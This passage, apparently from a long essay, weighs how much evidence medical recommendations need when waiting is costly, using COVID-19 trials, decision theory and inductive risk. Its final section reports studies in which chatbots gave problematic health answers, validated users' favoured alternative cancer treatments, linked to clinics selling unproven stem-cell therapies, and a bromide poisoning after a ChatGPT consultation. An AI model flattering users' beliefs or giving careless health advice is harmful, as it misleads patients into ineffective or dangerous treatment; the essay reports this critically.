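In this case, the cautious advisor's recommendation was the harmful one. Of every hundred ventilated patients whose doctors followed WHO's advice that spring, about 12 died who would have survived if they had been given a drug that costs a few dollars. The permissive advisor would have been right to recommend the drug for those patients, but if it had recommended the drug to everyone infected, it might have killed some people with mild disease. The higher death rate in the bottom row could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat people with mild disease.

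The best advice in March was to consider dexamethasone for patients on ventilators, preferably in a trial, and to avoid it in mild cases. This advice was possible because the Spanish trial had randomised people with a closely related condition. An advisor would not have reached it by waiting for proof in COVID-19 itself, or by recommending any treatment that was cheap.

Caution also delayed trials. *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* (Winters and Schilling, 2025) describes COPCOV, a trial of whether chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine could prevent COVID-19 in health workers. Its investigators contacted colleagues in 76 countries. Where they applied, the median time to a first decision was 104 days, and only Britain and Thailand approved the trial in time for the first waves of 2020. In May, *The Lancet* published a paper that linked hydroxychloroquine to heart damage, and Britain's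 regulator in effect stopped the trial for about a month. The paper rested on falsified data and was retracted within two weeks, but regulators and ethics committees in more than half the countries where the investigators had applied kept citing it for another two years.

The COPCOV trial, which tested chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for preventing COVID-19, enrolled fewer than 5,000 of its planned 40,000 participants. About 10.3% of those on the drugs developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 12.2% on placebo, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A clear result in 2020 could have given health workers modest protection before vaccines arrived if the drugs work, or settled the dispute over them if they don't.

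### How wide use got in the way of trials

Wide use of a drug can make it harder to test, as happened with ivermectin in Peru, the country that had done the most to promote it. Patricia García, a former health minister who was running a trial there, told *Nature* in October 2020 that about eight in ten people who came forward couldn't take part because they had already taken the drug.

Wide use can also take doses away from trials. The FDA noted that by March 2020 doctors were prescribing so much hydroxychloroquine that researchers had trouble getting enough of it. Publicity also led researchers to start far too many trials of the drug. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pools 28 trials, and the 14 unpublished ones averaged 93 patients each. Two trials, RECOVERY and WHO's Solidarity, contributed almost two thirds of all the patients. Most of the small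 trials could not have settled anything alone, and their patients might have helped answer the question sooner in a large one. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, also worried about weak studies crowding out better ones, according to Citeline's *Pandemic Clinical Trials Need More Top-Down Control, Gottlieb Says*.

RECOVERY avoided these problems by making enrolment part of ordinary hospital care. The organisers enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the protocol. Doctors explained the trial, took consent, filled in a short online form, and learned at once which treatment the computer had chosen. Hospital pharmacies already stocked most of the drugs. Staff completed one more short form when the patient died, went home or reached day 28, and the organisers took much of the remaining information from National Health Service records. They measured death, which is hard to misjudge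 even when everyone knows who got the drug. The trial compared several drugs with the same usual-care group, so fewer patients had to go without a drug than in separate trials.

The chief medical officers of the four UK nations also wrote to hospitals on 1 April, urging them to enrol patients in the national trials and discouraging the use of unproven drugs outside them. The letter mattered as much as the design of RECOVERY, one of those trials. A British doctor who wanted to give a patient hydroxychloroquine could try to get it through RECOVERY, which about 11,000 patients had joined by early June.

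Britain had advantages, mainly a single health service with linked records, but poorer countries can run trials of this kind too. WHO designed its Solidarity trial to add little work for overworked hospitals, and by April 2021 the trial had enrolled more than 12,000 patients in over 30 countries (WKAR, 2021).

### Should a pandemic lower the standards for research?

In April 2020, Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* against what they called pandemic research exceptionalism. Kimmelman defined the term in Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting".

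*COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons, 2020) summarises their argument, which starts from the purpose of research. Doctors and governments need research to reduce their uncertainty, and they need it more in a pandemic. Urgency doesn't make a badly designed trial more informative. Such a trial also uses up patients, staff and drugs that a better trial needs, and these are scarcest in an emergency. And when hundreds of teams run small trials, some will report a benefit by luck, and people will hear about those drugs. If researchers test 40 useless drugs, and each trial has a one in 40 chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%.

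London and Kimmelman wanted sponsors to test several treatments side by side under one protocol, as the RECOVERY trial did. They asked doctors to join large trials and avoid both small uncontrolled studies and off-label use that might interfere with recruitment. They advised health authorities not to make public recommendations about unproven treatments, and to publicise the progress of good trials instead.

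Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, also oppose exceptions. They cite a British Medical Association report that lists a perceived urgent scientific need among the risk factors for abusive research.

One reply is that this leaves sick people with nothing while the trials run. Philosophy, et cetera (2021), a philosopher's blog, argues that in a pandemic "innovation must be permitted by default", and disputes the assumption that doing nothing is better than doing something imperfect. This is a good argument against banning unproven treatments, but it gives much weaker support for a government recommending them.

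Two economists, Manski and Tetenov (2020), give the strongest reply in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*. They accept that treatments need randomised trials, but they think doctors use the results badly. In an early Chinese trial of lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment, 19 of 99 COVID-19 patients on the drugs died, compared with 25 of 100 on standard care. The investigators concluded that the drugs had no benefit, because the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it. Manski and Tetenov object that requiring statistical significance favours standard care when the evidence is uncertain. That may be reasonable when standard care is good, but in early 2020 doctors had improvised standard care for COVID-19 within weeks.

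They suggest choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. Suppose a drug really lowers the death rate from 25% to 20%. After a trial of this size, doctors who insist on statistical significance would adopt it only 13% of the time, and doctors who follow the simpler rule 79% of the time. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that conventional tests ignore how much patients lose from each kind of mistake.

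In this case the simpler rule would have picked an ineffective drug. RECOVERY later found that 23% of patients on lopinavir–ritonavir died, compared with 22% on usual care. One error doesn't refute the rule, since its defenders expect it to fail fairly often in small trials, and adopting a useless drug leads to fewer deaths than rejecting a good one. But adopting a useless drug still causes side effects and wastes money, and it can make the larger trial harder to finish.

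London and Kimmelman are right about how to do research in a pandemic, and Manski and Tetenov are at least partly right about how to act on it. Their positions are compatible because a government can insist on random assignment and still act on a promising randomised result before it is conclusive. Manski and Tetenov limit their proposal to trials of carefully chosen treatments, with no financial conflict of interest and all the important outcomes reported. Their rule would have supported dexamethasone for ventilated patients in March 2020, if one accepts that the Spanish trial was close enough to apply to them. It does not support the early use of hydroxychloroquine, plasma or ivermectin, because none of them had a sound randomised result.

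### The ministry's request

The ministry has a cell culture result, 40 recoveries and a trial that could report in eight weeks. The advisor should tell it not to recommend the pill to everyone infected, and to put its effort into getting the trial done. In month one the ministry could have said:

"We do not know whether this pill helps people with the new virus. It stops the virus in the laboratory, but so do many drugs that fail in patients. Please do not take it for this infection except in the national trial, which any hospital can join from Monday. If you already take it for another disease, keep taking it, and we will protect your supply. We will publish the result as soon as we have it, and change this advice the same day if the pill works."

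That statement would have been true of hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and dexamethasone, but some ventilated patients outside the trial would have died for lack of dexamethasone. The ministry should therefore ask its advisor, for every candidate, whether anyone has run a randomised trial in a similar disease. No one has for the pill, but where such a trial exists, the ministry can tell doctors about the result and let them use the drug for the patients it seems to fit.

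The advisor can also help choose a trial that will give an answer. About one in a hundred infected people dies, so a trial open to anyone infected would need more than 40,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.75%. The country won't have that many cases for more than four weeks, and then the investigators must wait to see who dies. If one in five hospital patients dies, a trial in hospitals would need fewer than 2,000 participants to detect a fall from 20% to 15%. The ministry should start with the hospital trial and run a second one in patients at home, with hospital admission as the main outcome, because a drug that fails in hospital may still work earlier in the illness, as plasma apparently does. Even so, eight weeks is optimistic, since RECOVERY, which was exceptionally fast, took eleven to reach its first result.

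To move that quickly, the ministry should have its regulator and ethics committees review the protocol at the same time, within days, and accept one national decision for all hospitals. It should invite neighbouring countries to join in case its own epidemic fades. Hospitals that no trial can reach could use the pill under monitored conditions like those of MEURI, if supplies allow. The ministry should also write down now what result would make it recommend the pill, and arrange to stock enough of it. Britain's health service began using dexamethasone for COVID-19 on the day investigators announced the trial result, before they had published a paper.

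## How much evidence a recommendation needs when waiting is costly

In the spring of 2020, some COVID-19 patients died because doctors were waiting for proof that dexamethasone worked. Others took hydroxychloroquine without such proof, and it put them at risk of heart problems and did not help them. An advisor has to answer before it knows whether a drug works, so it needs a way to act on the probability that it does.

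### The basic rule

Suppose a treatment has probability p of producing a benefit B and probability q of producing a harm H, with B and H measured in the same unit. The expected value of treating is pB − qH, which is positive only if pB exceeds qH.

For the woman with pancreatic cancer, the unit can be one percentage point in her chance of living another year. If her monthly risk of dying stays constant and she has an even chance of living four months, she has about one chance in eight of living twelve. Suppose the drug could raise that chance by 20 points, lower it by 10, or leave it unchanged for patients like her. The advisor estimates a 0.30 probability that the drug does more harm than good. Only two of the 30 people in the trial had serious liver damage, but she is sicker than the trial's patients were, and a trial that small could easily miss other dangers.

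If the probability that the drug helps is 0.10, the expected benefit is 2 points and the expected harm is 3, so taking the drug leaves her 1 point worse off on average. If the probability is 0.20, the expected benefit is 4 points and she gains 1. She breaks even at 0.15. Whether she should take the drug therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows to within five percentage points.

In the 1970s, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a threshold for treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives a simple version. Score good health without treatment as 1 and untreated disease as 0, and suppose that surgery always removes the disease but leaves the patient at 0.9 because of its side effects. Surgery is then the better choice if the probability of disease is above 0.1. As Manski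 points out, the doctor doesn't need to know the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it is on. So an advisor with little time should look first for evidence that could move the probability across 0.1, and can skip evidence that could only move it from 0.03 to 0.05.

### Where to start with p

Published success rates give a starting estimate. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports how often drugs passed each stage of testing from 2014 to 2023, based on 10,954 development programmes. The last column is the product of the success rates for the remaining stages.

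| Stage | Passed this stage | Won approval after entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The woman's drug has finished phase 1, so the table suggests a p of about 0.14, just below her break-even point. Cancer drugs do worse than average, and only 4.7% go from phase 1 to approval. If they pass phase 1 as often as other drugs do, about 10% of those entering phase 2 are approved, and taking the drug would lose her a point.

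But Raus (2016), in *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs*, quotes an older estimate that 34% of cancer drugs entering phase 2 won approval. With that figure, she would gain almost 4 points. An advisor that quoted only one of these estimates would in effect have made the decision for her. The newer estimate is the better guide because success rates have fallen considerably since the 2000s and, according to IQVIA (2026), are now steady. All such figures need care, though. According to *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from databases that the industry curates. Many drugs also have no final result yet. In *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs*, 27 of 261 drugs first tested in the United States had won approval, but 227 were still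 in development or had an unknown status.

Approval is also an imperfect measure of whether a drug works. Companies drop some drugs because they see no market for them, so a few of the failures may have been good drugs. But regulators also approve many cancer drugs that raise one-year survival by much less than 20 percentage points, so for a benefit that large, p is probably below the approval rate.

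The advisor should then adjust the estimate for what it knows about this drug. Tumours shrank in three of the 30 trial participants. This 10% response rate should hardly change p, because *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma* puts typical response rates in phase 1 cancer trials at 5 to 20% over the past two decades. It would help to know the doses. Researchers usually give the first few participants a very low dose and raise it step by step, and *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* notes that many participants may therefore get too little of the drug for it to work. If all three responses came from the ten people on the highest dose, the response rate at that dose was 30%, and p should go up. If both cases of liver damage came from the same ten people, q should go up as well.

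The antibody in the outbreak ward has only been tested in animals, and treatments with only animal evidence have a poor record. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed up treatments for sudden injuries after they had worked in rats and mice. Of 83 drug treatments that reached human trials and had a known outcome, regulators approved three (4%) for the use the researchers had tested and another four with caveats, for a total of 8%. Monkeys resemble people more closely than mice do, and attacking a virus directly may be simpler than treating a brain injury. The doctor could reasonably start with an estimate somewhat above 4 to 8% for the antibody's chance of working, but not 50%.

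AI models can refine these estimates a little. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that predicts drug approvals with an AUC of about 0.8, which means that, given one drug that won approval and one that didn't, the model ranks the approved drug higher about 80% of the time. But a model can rank drugs well and still give probabilities that are all twice as high as they should be, which would be enough to reverse the advice to this patient.

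### Does a dying patient have nothing to lose?

Many people would reject this arithmetic for someone who is about to die anyway. *Nothing to lose*, an interview study about cancer trials that did not aim to cure, found that both patients and clinicians kept returning to the thought in its title. One patient called accepting a trial "a 'no brainer'". This argument sets H in the rule at zero, so that any chance of benefit justifies treatment. It is right only if the woman has nothing left that the drug could take from her.

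She has about four months, and a drug that makes her liver fail could leave her with two weeks. Even a harmless treatment would take up some of that time. In *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, children in phase 1 trials spent a median of 1.5 months on the treatment, and about three quarters had no measurable response. In *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, which pools many such trials, about one child in ten responded and one in 50 died from the drug's effects. Children's cancers differ from hers, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show a real risk that the drug would shorten her life.

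She can also lose comfort. Raus's main reply to the argument is that a dying patient may spend her last days in unnecessary pain. Two weeks of severe nausea would take up more than a tenth of the time she has left.

Money will matter to her family, even if it may seem unimportant to her now. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* points out that a US company that agrees to supply an unapproved drug doesn't have to supply it free. Insurers may also refuse to pay for treating its side effects.

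A patient who tries an unproven drug can easily miss out on palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. If she travels to a cancer centre twice a week for blood tests, she may put off arranging care at home until it is too late to help her much, and some hospices won't take people who are still trying to treat the cancer. Taking the drug could also keep her out of a trial, because many trials exclude people who have recently taken an experimental drug. She is too ill for the next trial of this drug, but a different trial might otherwise accept her.

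So H isn't zero. The argument is still partly right, because she would lose fewer months to an early death than most people would. If a drug has a 2% chance of killing whoever takes it, a healthy person with 30 years to live loses about seven months of expected life by taking it, while she loses between two and three days. Raus quotes Walker and colleagues, who argue that precaution "loses at least some of its moral force" when the patient is likely to die anyway. They are right about the risk of death, but their argument doesn't apply to pain or debt.

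The slogan "nothing to lose" can also support the opposite choice. Three patients in the interview study felt they had nothing to lose by declining a trial, and chose standard chemotherapy, which seemed safer to them. When a patient says she has nothing to lose, an advisor should ask what she hopes to do in the next four months, because her answer may show that she has quite a lot to lose.

### The value of finding out

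So far the rule has covered only one patient. Suppose that thousands of people will get the disease, that p is 0.20, and that doctors can either treat everyone now or test the drug first and use it only if it works. Treating everyone now gains 1 point per patient. If doctors test first, people who fall ill before the result gain nothing, but each later patient gains 0.20 × 20, or 4 points on average, because later patients get the benefit if the drug works and avoid the harm if it doesn't.

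If f is the share of patients who fall ill after the result, testing gains 4f points per patient, averaged over all patients. It therefore beats treating everyone now if f is more than a quarter. The case for making people wait gets weaker as the evidence for the drug gets stronger. At a p of 0.10, treating everyone now does harm on average, so testing is better however few patients fall ill after the result. At a p of 0.50, with the same q, treating everyone now gains 7 points per patient and testing gains 10 per later patient, so testing is better only if f is more than 70%.

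A quarter is a low threshold in a growing epidemic. When cases double every week, half of all patients so far fell ill in the past week. If the ministry gets its trial result just one week before the epidemic stops growing, at least half of all patients will fall ill after the result.

This calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that doctors learn nothing from untested use, and it leaves out the trial's own patients. The second assumption is often nearly true, as it was for convalescent plasma in 2020. Leaving out the trial's patients slightly understates the case for testing, because those who get the drug also gain 1 point each on average.

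The first assumption makes a bigger difference. Manski and Tetenov calculate that a trial with about 100 patients in each group would miss a fall in the death rate from 25% to 15% in 57.4% of cases if doctors required a statistically significant result. If a test of the cancer drug missed a real benefit that often, each later patient would gain only 1.7 points, and testing would be better only if at least 59% of patients came later. This example is pessimistic, since a 20-point benefit is easier to detect than a 10-point one. But many useful drugs have small effects, and a small trial that misses them delays treatment and then wrongly suggests that the drug doesn't work.

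Investigators could run a larger trial, but that usually takes longer. Manski and Tetenov's simpler rule, to use whichever treatment did better, needs far fewer patients than a significance test. They measure a rule by its expected loss in the worst case, where expected loss is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the extra deaths that follow. With 100 patients in each group, their rule has a worst-case loss of about 1.2 deaths per hundred patients. A significance test needs about 4,000 patients in each group to do as well. Manski reports that a trial of melanoma surgery enrolled 1,939 people, when 488 would have been enough to keep the expected loss within what the investigators seemed willing to accept. Trials that small are likely to miss rare side effects, so they are better suited to treatments for a disease that kills quickly than to a pill that millions of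 people would take for mild symptoms.

The woman with pancreatic cancer can't join the trial, so none of this gives her a reason to wait. Unless doses are scarce, her advisor can weigh her own gains and losses without considering later patients. The advisor should recommend the trial to someone who could join it.

### Inductive risk

The break-even point of 0.15 is qH divided by B, so it depends on how bad the harm is compared with the benefit. A patient who would give up a great deal to avoid dying in hospital has a larger H and would need stronger evidence before taking the same drug.

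Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas about studies of whether dioxins harm animals. Governments will regulate dioxins too strictly if scientists accept weak evidence of harm, and too loosely if scientists demand very strong evidence. No experiment can determine which mistake is worse, so someone has to make that judgment.

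Standards that look purely technical also depend on value judgments. Medical researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that doesn't work and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that does. Manski finds no justification in statistical theory for tolerating the second mistake so much more than the first. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* argues that the usual thresholds are far too strict for terminal illness, where patients lose more by missing a good drug. Choosing what to measure involves values too. Trials of the blood thinner warfarin have usually treated strokes as the main outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one, although a patient may care a great deal about both.

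The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends this reply, along with Isaac Levi's point that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. On this view, the advisor should tell the woman that the drug has perhaps a 10 to 14% chance of helping people like her, and leave the decision to her.

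Jeffrey's reply is good practical advice, but the estimate still depends on values. The advisor had to choose between success rates of 10%, 14% and 34%, and to decide when to stop searching for more. If it stops early, she gets an answer sooner but with a greater risk of error. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that people who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of how they have to report their results. An advisor that reports 14% as "unlikely" may discourage a patient who would have accepted those odds.

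The reply also works less well for the ministry. The ministry can publish a probability, but most people will want to know whether to take the pill, and they won't all work out their own break-even points. Any advice it gives them will reflect a view about which mistake is worse.

### Three decision rules for the ministry

When the ministry can't estimate the probabilities well, it might want a rule for choosing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of every 100,000 infected people die without the pill. The pill might prevent 250 of those deaths, do nothing, or disturb the heart's rhythm and cause 100 extra deaths.

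| Deaths per 100,000 infected | If the pill works | If the pill harms |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry recommends the pill | 750 | 1,100 |
| Ministry does not recommend it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The ministry needs probabilities to calculate expected value. Most drugs that stop a virus in a dish fail in patients, so suppose the ministry gives the pill a 5% chance of working and a 20% chance of doing harm. Recommending the pill would then save 12.5 lives per 100,000 people on average and cause 20 deaths, so the ministry shouldn't do it. If the pill's chance of working were above 8%, with the same chance of harm, the ministry should recommend it.

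*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes one of many definitions of precaution: when experts disagree, judge each policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert. Under this rule, the ministry should also not recommend the pill, because the most pessimistic expert expects 1,100 deaths with it and everyone expects 1,000 without it.

Minimax regret, which Manski favours when decision-makers have no credible probabilities, leads to a different answer. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was possible. The regret is 100 deaths if the ministry recommends the pill and it does harm, and 250 if the ministry doesn't recommend it and it works. Under this rule the ministry makes the choice with the smaller maximum regret, so if everyone must get the same advice, it should recommend the pill. Dominitz and Manski show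 that in a simple choice between two treatments, this is the same as judging the pill by the midpoint of its possible effects. These range from 100 extra deaths to 250 fewer, so the midpoint is 75 fewer deaths.

The result changes again if the ministry can treat some people and not others. Manski gives a formula for the share who should get the new treatment, here 250/350, or about 71%. The ministry will regret not treating the other 29% if the pill works, and treating the 71% if it does harm. In both cases the regret is about 71 deaths per 100,000, compared with 100 if everyone gets the pill. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) uses this quantity to value learning. If a trial showed for certain what the pill does, the regret would fall to zero, so by this measure finding out is worth up to 71 lives per 100,000.

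A ministry that chose the 71% by lot and recorded who died would be running a randomised trial. Minimax regret is most useful here because it gives a reason to divide people between the treatments, even before counting what later patients gain from the trial's results.

Minimax regret is much less convincing as a rule for telling a whole country what to take. It gives the full 250 lives the same weight whether the pill has a 50% chance of saving them or a 1% chance. In the first month of an epidemic there may be 40 old drugs that could conceivably cut deaths by a quarter, and the rule would favour all of them. The result also depends heavily on the worst case. If the pill could cause 300 extra deaths instead of 100, the rule would reject it.

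Precaution has the opposite fault, since it gives no weight to how much good a treatment might do. It would have ruled out dexamethasone for patients on ventilators in March 2020, because some experts expected steroids to increase deaths. Applied strictly, it would also keep the pill from volunteers in a trial, so nobody would find out whether the pill works.

A better argument for precaution is that the table lists only the dangers people have thought of. Dominitz and Manski allow for this by giving unforeseen outcomes a weight between 0 and 1, according to how seriously the decision-maker takes them. In the ministry's case, unforeseen harm reverses the choice under minimax regret if its weight multiplied by the possible extra deaths per 100,000 people is more than 250. With a weight of 0.1, the pill would have to be able to kill more than 2,500 people per 100,000 in some way that nobody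 expects. That is hard to believe of a pill that people have taken for decades at the same dose, though easier to believe of an antibody that no human has ever received.

The ministry should base its advice on expected value, because success rates for similar drugs give it a rough estimate of p, the probability that the drug works, and that is better than having no estimate. It should also check whether its advice would change if p were two or three times as high. Here it would, because the advice changes when p reaches 8%, and a decision that close is a strong reason to get the trial done quickly.

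### What lowers the bar

A treatment that a patient can stop in time needs less evidence, because stopping limits the harm. Suppose weekly blood tests would catch liver damage early enough to stop the cancer drug and halve its possible harm, from 10 points to 5. The woman's break-even point would fall from 0.15 to 0.075. At a p of 0.10, she would gain half a point on average instead of losing one point. The advisor can therefore sometimes help her more by improving the plan than by refining its estimate of p. Stopping the antibody would not limit its harm in the same way, because it stays in the body for weeks after a single dose.

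A recommendation also needs less evidence when the treatment has little known harm, provided that enough people have taken it for harm to show up. A drug that has injured none of 30 people could still injure one in ten. The pill has a much longer record, but only in people with the disease it already treats. Hydroxychloroquine also had a long record in other diseases, which didn't establish that it was safe for COVID-19 patients.

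When a short, real deadline makes it impossible to wait and find out whether a treatment works, the main reason for holding back one with a small positive expected value is gone. But the deadline doesn't make the treatment any more likely to work. If the expected value is negative, as it is for the woman at a p of 0.10 without the blood tests, the deadline gives her no reason to take the drug.

Recording the outcome also helps later patients, if somebody collects the records. They seldom show that a treatment works, but they may quickly show that it does serious harm. For example, if the first three patients given the antibody all stop breathing within an hour, the doctor treating the fourth needs to know.

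A national recommendation to take the ministry's pill is much harder to reverse than one person's decision to take it, since anyone can stop tomorrow. The ministry can withdraw the recommendation in an afternoon, but by then many people will have heard that the pill works, and some will go on believing it whatever the trial finds.

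## How an AI advisor differs from a physician

A physician who recommends an unproven treatment usually recommends it to one patient, whom she has examined and expects to see again. An AI advisor may recommend the same treatment to thousands of people in a day, without examining any of them or learning what happened to them. How much these differences matter depends first on how good the AI's advice is.

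### How well AI systems answer questions about treatments

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Future Health's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or harm. A fifth were highly problematic. The chatbots gave few caveats and declined only two questions.

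The researchers also looked for false balance, where an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. Suppose the man with a curable lymphoma asks about his options and gets a list of pros and cons for chemotherapy and for herbs. Even if every item is true, he could still conclude that the choice is a matter of taste.

This audit probably exaggerates how often ordinary users get bad answers, because the researchers worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They also used free versions that are now almost two years old. Results varied by topic. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, according to ScienceAlert, while CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* lists stem cells among the weakest topics. The chatbots gave highly problematic answers to only 7% of closed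 questions, which had a fixed set of possible answers, but to 32% of open questions, which the woman with pancreatic cancer is likely to ask.

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, cerebral palsy and Alzheimer's disease, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026). Clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments for all three conditions. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments and only 3.7% led to governments and other public institutions. The share of links to businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

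With differences that large, companies can do something about the problem. But an answer can link to a clinic without recommending its treatment, and an answer with good links can still be a bad one. Grok, for example, had the fewest commercial links in this study but the largest share of problematic answers in Tiller's, at 58%. The university names the chatbots but not their versions.

Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested whether chatbots go along with what the user already believes. Between March and September 2025 they asked 14 models five questions about each of 30 cancer treatments, half standard and half alternative, in versions where the user either favoured or doubted the treatment. Responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations where the user's view conflicted with the evidence, compared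 with 5.1% where it agreed. For alternative treatments, responses were unsafe in 15.4% of conversations when the user was in favour and 1.6% when the user was doubtful.

The critical failures are somewhat less alarming than they look, because 105 of the 111 conversations with one involved promotional text for a blog, which the last of the five questions asked for and few patients would want. Still, a model actively endorsed something harmful in 43 of the 1,272 conversations. The exact percentages are rough, since another AI model, GPT-5-mini, scored the conversations, and its overall verdict matched the human one only 73% of the time in a pilot. But the gap between the two kinds of user is large enough to take seriously. People who ask about an unproven treatment often hope to hear that it works.

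Even an AI advisor given the right trial results can answer inconsistently. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the abstracts of relevant randomised trials and asked about the treatments in positive and negative wording. When they asked the same question twice, the answers pointed in the same direction 76.2% of the time. When they reversed the wording, agreement fell to 72.0%, so wording had a smaller effect than chance. Some of the disagreements were mild, since "no difference" counted as conflicting with "uncertain", and the average includes three small models.

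Other studies are more favourable to chatbots. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that chatbots' answers about cancer pills were accurate overall, though hard to read and only moderately complete. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and a medical chatbot called Docus gave no incorrect information about the vaccine and invented no sources. Both studies concern products with a large and settled literature, whereas an unproven treatment has a small one, and its sellers may have written much of what is online.

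Newer models probably do better. OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant had 71% fewer factual problems in its health answers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). The newest models in Yun's test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so none of these error rates should be applied directly to the best current systems. But a model's age doesn't reliably indicate how safe it is. In Kouzy's test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the oldest models, tied for the best result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each had one unsafe conversation out of about 120. More than a third of conversations were unsafe with the worst two, DeepSeek R1 Distill and Gemma 3 4B, which are smaller models that anyone can download.

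### What a physician has that a chat lacks

Much of a doctor's advantage over an AI advisor comes from having more information about the patient. ScienceAlert describes a test of 21 leading models. When the models had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, they failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%. The woman with pancreatic cancer can tell an advisor that she feels tired, but she may not know that her liver is failing, which could make the drug lethal rather than a reasonable gamble.

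A patient can upload her records, and a good AI advisor will read them faster than her oncologist. But it can't tell whether they are complete, or whether last month's blood test still reflects the state of her liver. People also leave things out. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute in which chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full details. But members of the public who used the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, because they omitted symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them.

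An AI advisor also usually can't follow up with a patient. Weekly blood tests could halve the possible harm from the cancer drug, but someone has to order them, read them and tell her to stop the drug if the results are bad. The chat may end once she has her answer. If she comes back three weeks later with yellow skin, the advisor has to recognise an emergency from her description. According to ArentFox Schiff, researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies.

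These gaps matter less to the clinician in the outbreak ward, who is with the patient and can examine him again in an hour. The ministry mainly needs good figures on the epidemic, which it should have, because it isn't asking about any one patient. The gaps put the patient who asks for herself at the most risk, and she is also the least able to spot a mistake.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online for three months. Bromide is poisonous in large amounts, and the level in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He had hallucinations, spent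 three weeks in hospital and recovered.

His doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what it contained. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. From the dates, the doctors thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A doctor would almost certainly have asked. One case can't show how often this happens, and a current model may well handle the question better. But even an accurate answer could have led to this mistake if it was given without finding out that he planned to eat the bromide.

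### Lawsuits and the law

A patient injured by careless medical advice can sue the doctor for malpractice, and the doctor can lose her licence. These risks give her a reason to be careful, and sometimes too careful. Courts are only beginning to decide what an AI company owes when its system gives careless advice.

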